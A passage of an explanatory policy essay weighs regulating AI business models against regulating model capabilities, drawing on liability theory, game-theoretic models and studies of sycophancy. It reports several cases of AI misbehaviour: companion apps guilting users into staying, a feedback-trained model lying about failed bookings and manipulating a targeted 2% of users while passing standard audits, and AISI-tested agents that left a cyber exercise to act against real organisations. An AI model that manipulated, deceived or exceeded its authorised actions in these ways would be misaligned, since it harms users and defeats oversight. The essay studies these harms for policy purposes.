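# Should AI Regulation Target Business Models or Model Capabilities?

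## Two kinds of harm and five things a rule can target

A law regulating artificial intelligence (AI) can target the way a company earns money, the design of a product, the purpose someone uses it for, the underlying model, or the company that trained the model. Choosing among these is hard partly because AI causes harm in more than one way. Some harms come mainly from how companies make money, for instance by holding users' attention for as long as they can. Others come mainly from what the most advanced models can do, regardless of who pays for them or how.

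A companion chatbot keeps up an emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found that 37% drew a reply using guilt, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the user there, like "You're leaving already?" The apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so longer conversations can earn the firm more.

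The other case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, working without human help, had taken over a simulated company network that was hardened against attack. The test had no human defenders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models a better start than the institute intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

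OpenAI's models would have the same skill if the company gave them away, and a chatbot years behind the best can produce a guilt-laden goodbye. So a ban on advertising in chatbots would not make the network attack any harder, and a law that covered only the largest models might miss every companion app on the market.

### From training run to revenue

The five targets are easier to tell apart when applied to a single product. Suppose a small firm sells a companion app that runs on another company's model.

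The first company involved is the developer, which trains the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model to predict missing words in a vast body of text gives it an internal representation that lets it take on tasks nobody trained it for. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability is something the model can do if someone tries to get it to, whether or not anyone does in practice. The trigger for a model-based rule is a property of the model, such as its training compute or a measured capability.

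The developer then shapes the model's behavior through further training, called post-training. Commercial motives can enter at this point, before any app exists. If the developer rewards the replies that users like best, the model may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. De Freitas and colleagues trace sycophancy in chatbots to this sort of training. The model's traits are therefore harder to separate from how the company makes money than the two opening cases suggest.

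Next the model leaves the developer. One firm may fine-tune it for a particular job, another may build it into an app, and the deployer offers the product to users. In the example, the small firm does all three, though some large companies are both developer and deployer. The firm gives the chatbot a name and a personality, decides what it remembers, and decides, or fails to decide, how it responds when a user says goodbye. A product-design rule applies at this stage and governs the features or outputs of a product offered to users. Wang and colleagues discuss one possible rule, which would require image generators to have filters that stop people from making sexual images of real individuals.

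A use-based rule instead targets what a model is used for, such as hiring or lending. If the same model runs both the companion app and a bank's loan-screening tool, a rule on lending decisions would apply to the bank but not to the companion app.

Finally, money flows back along the chain. A business model here means how a company earns revenue from an AI product, whether through advertising, subscriptions, in-app purchases or usage fees. A business-model rule limits how a company may earn revenue or what it may optimise for. It might forbid advertising inside companion chatbots, or forbid engagement optimisation, which is training or designing a product to increase how long or how often people use it. Firms along the chain may have different incentives. The app maker may want long conversations because it sells advertising. A developer that bills by the volume of text also gains from them,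 but one that charges a flat licence fee does not.

The fifth target is the company itself. An entity-based rule applies to a firm because of some property of the firm, such as its revenue or research spending, and can cover anything the firm does.

Where a rule applies on this chain affects who can realistically comply with it. Wang and colleagues note that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of the uses to which other firms will put it, and that courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. Once several firms have modified a model, a court also needs more time and money to work out whose change caused the damage. Wang and colleagues still do not excuse developers, because there are few of them, everyone downstream depends on them, and they keep control over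 the core of the system.

### Trigger and duty

Every rule has a trigger, which determines whom or what it covers, and a duty, which is what it requires. The two can have different targets. For example, a legislature could cover all companion chatbots (a product trigger) and forbid their makers to earn money from advertising in them (a business-model duty). It could also cover every developer above a certain size (a company trigger) and require each to test its models for hacking skill before release (a model duty).

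In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate a regime's trigger from its substance, and much of their case depends on this distinction. They favor a company trigger and offer a sample clause covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They also describe a hybrid, in which a statute could cover any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, then regulate the developer's conduct as a whole. That would include matters that involve no model, such as screening staff for people who might sabotage its safety systems.

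Lawmakers already use many kinds of triggers outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes two of them. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision because of their size, and online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the European Union (EU) face it because of their reach.

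| Law or proposal | Trigger | Duty | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A model: more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in compute costs | The developer writes safety plans and takes reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| Texas HB 1709 (considered in 2025) | A use: AI in decisions that materially affect access to jobs, banking, insurance and similar services | Developers, distributors and all but small business users write risk plans and impact assessments | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
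| Sample company clause | A company: more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development | Left open, from disclosure up to nuclear-style inspection | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| Hybrid statute | A model: the developer has trained at least one above 10^26 FLOP | Covers the developer's practices as a whole, including internal governance | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| EU Digital Services Act | Reach: at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Closer scrutiny of the platform or search engine | Bommasani and colleagues |

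Most of these triggers are proxies. A threshold of 10^26 operations is an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, though crossing it doesn't in itself make a model dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger based on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, headcount or revenue is a sensible line. Test results suit a law against misuse of a dangerous capability, and user counts suit a law about wide disruption.

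The trigger a rule can use depends partly on when the duty applies. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, but it learns how a model scores on tests only after building it, and how many people depend on it only after release. A duty about the choice of training data cannot sensibly depend on a measurement that the developer won't have for another year. Bommasani and colleagues also cite, as a warning, an earlier AI rule in New York that left regulated firms to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and there was little compliance.

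### Who argues for what

Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm a16z, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments should regulate how AI is used. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and leaves hammer-making alone, and governments likewise let engineers develop the internet's basic protocols without special rules. Perault argues that laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices already cover most AI harms, provided prosecutors have the training and staff to enforce them, and that rules on model development would mostly burden small firms that cannot afford the lawyers. a16z invests in technology companies, so it has a stake in this conclusion.

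The hammer comparison works best where a person chooses to do harm and a court can reach that person afterwards. It fits the companion app better than one might expect, because the firm itself is responsible for the manipulative reply and the unfair-practice laws on Perault's list might cover it without any new AI statute. The comparison fits badly where an AI agent does something nobody told it to do.

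Wang and colleagues also favour rules on uses and their consequences. They argue that the many applications of a general-purpose model share only technical features, such as size and compute, which track actual harm poorly. Rules based on those features are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They accept technical triggers as a last resort, when rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their examples include catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

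People who want to regulate the use of AI also disagree about how to do it. Ball's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) separates rules for each foreseen use of AI from rules on conduct, which apply whatever tool a person uses. The EU bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Ball found this odd because any manager may lawfully read an employee's face. But a manager cannot read every face in the building all day, which weakens the comparison. Perault is closer to favoring conduct rules, while Texas HB 1709 regulates particular uses. The two approaches place very different burdens on an ordinary business.

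The position that rules should centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, goes back largely to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They were concerned with models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, so many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They gave three reasons for special treatment: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is available, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* judged that the models of 2023 did not yet appear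 to have such capabilities, but it listed offensive hacking, which AISI has now measured, among those to watch for. It also called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems, which many later accounts of the dispute leave out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan share the concern about frontier risks but would regulate large developers rather than models. Their main reasons are that companies change more slowly than models and that some dangers, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm, are not tied to any particular model.

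Other critics also focus on companies, but worry about their power and profit motive. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, published in 2025, sets aside whether ChatGPT is useful and asks whether OpenAI's power, its link to Microsoft and "the business model of the tech economy" are good for society. The institute wants outright prohibitions on the most harmful uses, regulation of the whole AI life cycle, and an end to companies evaluating themselves. DAIR (2023), a research institute, published a similar statement by the "Stochastic Parrots" team, who had criticized large language models in a 2021 paper. They were responding to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They wrote that harm follows from what people and corporations do with automated systems, that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and that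 regulation should shape corporate choices now driven by profit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan could thus agree with AI Now that a rule should apply to large companies, but disagree about what it should require. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the company as a convenient way to regulate risky technical work. AI Now sees the company's power and business model as the problem, and requiring companies to publish safety tests would leave both in place.

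### Near-term and long-term

People often separate these camps by time, calling commercial harms "near-term" and the dangers of powerful models "long-term". The DAIR statement similarly contrasts "real and present" harms with hypothetical ones, and in March 2023 that was a fair description of much of the evidence.

On 28 July 2026 AISI was comparing two of its simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs an AI agent left the exercise and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI used, and AISI asked readers to interpret the episode with caution.

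Commercial harms can take a generation to show. AI Now says that products dependent on advertising and constant attention destroyed the business model of newsrooms over a few decades. The institute asserts this more than it demonstrates it, and newspapers had other troubles. But if the account is even half right, no single year would have looked like an emergency, and a law that waited for one would have come too late. The July test runs don't fit the labels either, because they belong with the supposedly distant dangers but have already happened. No change in how Anthropic or OpenAI bills its customers would have prevented them.

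## How to trace a harm to its cause

Calling a harm near-term or long-term does not tell a legislator what to regulate. It helps more to change one thing at a time, if only on paper, and see whether the harm is still there. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Would the harm persist if the same model earned money in another way?
2. Would it persist with a weaker model under the same incentives?
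3. Who could prevent it at the lowest cost?
4. Can people see the harm and repair it afterwards, or does someone have to prevent it?

Questions 1 and 2 are about causes, and questions 3 and 4 are about remedies. The person who causes a harm may not be the one who can best prevent it. For example, burglars cause burglaries, but a homeowner can often prevent one most cheaply by installing a better lock.

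### Two invented examples

All the figures in these two examples are invented. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and harms 0.2% of them, or 20,000 people, each year. Its developer trained it with a reward that depends partly on how long people keep talking to it. If the developer removes engagement from the reward and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 0.05%, or 5,000 people. If the developer keeps the reward but goes back to last year's weaker model, the rate is 0.18%, or 18,000 people. Removing engagement prevents 75% of the cases, while using the weaker model prevents 10%. A law that kept the newer model off the market would leave 90% of the harm in place.

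These figures don't show whether advertising caused the harm, because the test changed what the developer optimised for but not how it made money. A company that moved from advertising to subscriptions might keep the same reward, since subscribers who talk more may be more likely to renew, and then the harm would not fall. The figures support a rule on what companies may optimise for, but the case for a rule on advertising would require comparing the rewards a company would choose under each source of revenue.

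Suppose an attack tool breaks into a certain kind of network in 60% of attempts with the current model and in none with the earlier one. The current model's success rate is the same whether the seller charges a subscription or shows advertisements, so the harm seems to depend on capability alone.

But 60% is the success rate per attempt, and the price may affect how many people try. If 1,000 people a year attack with the subscription version and 3,000 with the free one, successful attacks rise from 600 to 1,800 even though the tool is no better. So for question 1, a legislator should count total harm, not just the success rate.

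Such numbers have to be measured in real use, which the assistant's developer could do by giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. Outsiders can rarely run that experiment, but they can check capability more easily, since a body like AISI can run old and new models against the same simulated network.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

The assistant's two shares add up to 85%, but the remaining 15% needs no explanation, because shares of this kind can overlap and can add up to far more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with made-up rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, 12 in 100,000 get the disease each year. The rate would be 3 if they did not smoke and 4 if they did not drink, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%.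 These shares add up to more than 100% because some cases need both causes and are counted in both shares.

Whether the assistant's shares overlap depends on a fourth measurement, the number of people harmed by last year's model without the engagement reward. If that number is 3,000, the two causes work separately, and removing both prevents 17,000 cases. If it is 5,000, the newer model does extra damage only when engagement is in the reward, and removing both causes prevents 15,000 cases, no more than removing engagement alone. For the attack tool, the capability accounts for 100% of the successful attacks, and so does the attacker, because every successful attack needs both.

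Rothman and Greenland also describe a breed of fowl whose shanks turn yellow only if the birds have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will blame the diet. Regulators can make the same mistake. A regulator who compares several AI models at companies that all sell advertising will find that capability matters, while one who compares several business models built on the same AI model will find that the business model matters.

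When a harm requires two causes together, legislators can prevent it by removing either one. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a hypothetical 1,000 people who smoke and work with asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. Eliminating smoking would have prevented 30 of these cases, and eliminating asbestos would have prevented 25. Both figures include the 21 cases that required both exposures. Where causes interact like this, legislators can choose which one to remove based on cost.

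### Who could prevent it most cheaply

Lawyers call the party in question 3 the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) uses this idea as the basis of a test for who should bear the cost of an accident. In the example of the invented assistant, the developer can change one reward in its next training run. App makers could add time limits, but every one of them would have to do so, and users would have to notice what was happening to them. The developer can therefore probably avoid the harm most cheaply.

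The cause of a harm is harder to identify when knowledge is spread across several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which users know best what they will do with a system but may not know of failures that companies further up have already found, so no one has all the relevant information. Control can also be divided, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls the part that failed should be liable for the fault. Under this proposal, a contract that names the app maker as owner of the system would not make that company liable for a model it cannot alter.

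*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule that places no liability on one of them encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. Its example is a human supervisor who is blamed for approving an AI agent's last step, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the mistake is not.

### Rules before the event and liability after it

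A safety rule tells companies in advance what precautions to take. Liability leaves that decision to them and makes them pay for any harm that results. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which works better: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

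A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts the first three into a model. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. But a company that fears only lawsuits minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that somebody sues and y is everything the company owns. For example, a hypothetical start-up with $5 million that could cause $500 million of damage and has an even chance of escaping a suit would take care as if the damage were $2.5 million.

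With safety rules, the problem is instead that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. In Shavell's numerical example, harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better than that standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, but worse when companies have $60,000 and victims sue half the time. Using both is often best. In the 90% case, adding liability lowers the ideal standard to $70, because most companies then take more care than the rule requires.

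Liability alone works poorly in both invented examples, for different reasons. The assistant's developer may be rich enough to pay, but the harm is hidden. Of the 20,000 people harmed, 5,000 would have been harmed without the engagement reward, and no user can tell whether the reward caused their harm, so few will sue. The developer holds the data that could show the effect. Shavell would ordinarily count this better knowledge in favour of liability, since the party that knows the risk then decides how much care to take. But if few people sue, the developer has little reason to act on what it knows. A duty to measure the harm and publish the result would help by making suits more likely. With the attack tool, everyone may see the damage, but it could exceed what the seller owns, and no payment would bring back stolen secrets.

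Long supply chains make it even harder to remedy a harm. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and backups that let engineers in other industries find and isolate a failure. Because a court may struggle to tell whose change to a model caused the damage, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Courts already face this problem in suits over AI products, including California's case against OpenAI.

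### How a rule on one company changes another

A rule can also change the behaviour of a company it does not cover. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular field. In its simplest version the only thing that varies is how safe the product is, and the game runs as follows:

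1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, at a cost equal to the square of that level.
4. The specialist may raise the level further, at a cost equal to the square of what it adds.
5. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety level. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

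Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each company raises safety by 0.25, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.50. If the developer did less, the specialist would not make up the difference, so the product would be less safe and the developer would lose money.

Now the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49. The developer can spend nothing, knowing that the law will make the specialist provide all the safety. The developer's revenue hardly falls and its costs disappear. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market, and safety is 0.49, lower than it was without any rule.

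The table applies the formulas from the game to several rules, with revenue split equally throughout.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's part | Specialist's part | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
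| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with an equal split any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 also lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers it by about a quarter. The 0.49 minimum still lowers safety if the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

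A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached by themselves cannot backfire, although one set too high could make them abandon the product. Placing the minimum on both companies prevents shirking, and in the last row of the table it also doubles safety and leaves both companies earning more than they would with no rule. Each wanted the other to invest more but could not trust a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding. A strict minimum on the specialist alone achieves the same safety in this example, but the specialist bears most of the cost and earns nothing.

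It is unclear how far this result carries over to real AI companies. It depends on costs that rise steeply, though Laufer and colleagues expect it to hold for other cost curves of that general shape. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. It finds no backfiring, as minimum standards raise spending on safety whether they apply to the developer or to its customers. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier game's simple cost curve and lack of competition among specialists. The developer in Tsoy's model may still spend too little on safety, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Both papers are theoretical and they disagree about backfiring, so the case for giving developers some duty of their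 own is stronger than the case that weak rules on deployers do damage.

The backfiring game also assumes that everyone obeys. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that see how closely an inspector is watching before deciding whether to be safe. If the chance of detection is low enough, they remain reckless. If specialists could ignore the rule, a developer could no longer count on them to fill the gap it left.

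Two other assumptions matter more for the choice between business models and capabilities. The game assumes that customers pay for safety, so companies provide some without a rule, and a weak rule can lead them to provide less. But what harms people in the invented assistant also earns the money. Its developer has little voluntary safety spending to cut, so even a weak rule is unlikely to make matters worse. The game also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer left undone. That may be true of a travel agency's chatbot, but thieves who copy a model that can break into networks will not be using the specialist's version.

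## Harms from engagement and advertising revenue

The developer of the hypothetical assistant harmed 15,000 people a year by rewarding long conversations. In a real company, several steps connect revenue to harm, and evidence for one step does not establish the others. The company earns money, for example from advertising. It picks a number that it can measure every day and that tends to rise with revenue, such as minutes of use. It then trains its model or designs its product to raise that number. The model's replies change, and the new replies affect the people who read them.

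Researchers know most about the later steps because they can study them experimentally, by training a small model on a chosen reward or showing volunteers a particular reply. Outsiders rarely see how a company chooses the metric it optimises.

### Why a longer session can be a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows formally how a company can raise engagement and leave its users worse off. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may decide that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

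Their model concerns a person scrolling through posts or videos, though a chatbot that always has another reply ready is a similar case. The person has two selves. The thoughtful self knows what the person really wants, while the impulsive self reaches for the next item without thinking. Four quantities describe a session:

- q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
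- p is the chance, after each item, that the impulsive self takes another one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.

The thoughtful self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W once the lost time comes off. After that the person would like to leave but cannot do so until the impulsive self lets go. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together:

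average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Someone who expects a negative net benefit never opens the app, so both quantities are zero. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average session (items) | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better content | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
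| Somewhat moreish content | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish content | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The company can measure session length but not how much the user benefits. Better content and very moreish content (content with a high p) both produce sessions of ten items, so the company cannot tell a delighted user from one who gets no benefit. If it raises p further, the user quits. A company that keeps making its content more moreish will therefore see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company changes only p, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

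Content that is hard to put down can still be good for people. Suppose that the harder content is to put down (higher p), the more valuable it is (v = 2 + p). The user then does best when p is about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a net benefit of 6.5. But sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.90, when they average 14.5 items and the net benefit is back to zero. Engagement is a reasonable guide to what users want up to a point, but session lengths alone are not enough to locate that point.

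The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no profit motive and wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it treats a long session as a sign of a happy user. A company with no advertising could make the same mistake. The researchers leave open how much the pursuit of profit adds to the harm.

### What models learn from users' approval

Many chatbot companies also collect a more direct signal than time spent, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on such ratings, supplied by other language models playing the users. The model behaved acceptably in almost all cases before training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

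In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when told of the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so an outside auditor who ran those tests would have passed it.

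Williams and colleagues tried two obvious fixes, and neither worked well. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, improved test scores but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Having another model remove bad conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. Their experiments show that rewarding approval can produce targeted manipulation, but don't measure how often it has done so in products.

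Sales are a more direct measure of revenue than approval is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models compete for simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, social media posts and election messages. In each contest, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They had told the models to be truthful.

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The same training cut the other model's share from 7.78% to 5.53%. In sales, the model that gained most from training misrepresented the product in 2.28% of its pitches before training and at most 2.60% after, or about one more pitch in 300. Harmful behaviour increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons El and Zou report, but most of the increases are small. Real people preferred the trained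 model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it validated whatever they said. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the company later acknowledged that it had not treated the problem as a reason to hold back the launch. Complaints continued after the withdrawal. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. One user had deliberately proposed weak business ideas to ChatGPT and found that it supported them all.

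### How companion apps say goodbye

Outsiders can see how a companion app's reward or design affects its behaviour, because anyone can open the app and say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found the 37% rate of manipulative replies using a scripted test. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. The 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app they included as a contrast.

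| App | Manipulative replies | Shows advertisements | Sells paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The three apps with advertisements did worse on average (43%) than the two that relied on paid extras (29%), but Chai, which shows advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Five apps from different companies are too few to separate the effect of advertising from their other differences. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, but it is an even weaker test of the business model because it also has a different purpose and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social aim.

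De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. People who received a neutral reply stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The paper gives the largest increase as 14 times, though these averages imply nearly 16. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. A company that counted messages would have recorded all of these as engagement.

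In another experiment with 1,160 people, the effect was the same after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic does not depend on a long relationship.

Competition for customers may discourage companies from making clinging chatbots, but not from using the curiosity hook, the tactic that had kept people longest. In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the chatbot begged the user to stay, and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. After the curiosity hook it was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye.

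### Weeks and months of use

A minute and a half of unwanted conversation is a small harm, but repeated use could matter more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, for comparison.

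At first, people found the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew instead. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month while their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off.

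The trial found no measurable improvement in psychological or social health after four weeks, but this is not evidence of harm. It randomised the chatbot's manner, not how the company earned revenue, so it did not directly test the effects of business models. The results are still relevant to how companies train chatbots, because developers usually collect people's preferences after brief exchanges, and those early preferences overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

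The most alarming cases did not occur in trials. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Every person's logs contained signs of delusion, and one person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

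Messages about romance or the chatbot's supposed feelings occurred much more often in long conversations. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who talk for hours might eventually reach these subjects. Moore and colleagues say the logs are consistent with either explanation. Many of the 19 participants came through a support group, and the researchers dropped logs without delusions. The study also had no comparison group, so it can describe delusional spirals but cannot estimate how common they are or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

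Other users benefit from chatbots. De Freitas found in earlier work that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list did. Kirk's trial may have found no benefit because it recruited a cross-section of the public, most of whom had no such illness, and because its chatbot was not a therapy product. That is a guess, since no trial has directly compared these groups and products.

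Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. One could not afford $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Participants valued immediate, nonjudgmental answers. Some also described dependence, and several kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users living with trauma or isolation who deliberately sought affirming replies from chatbots. Warmth is much of what these users come for, so a rule that removed it would take away a benefit along with the harm.

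### Advertising inside the answer

Advertising can harm users by changing the advice they get, even if it doesn't lengthen the conversation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that each model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

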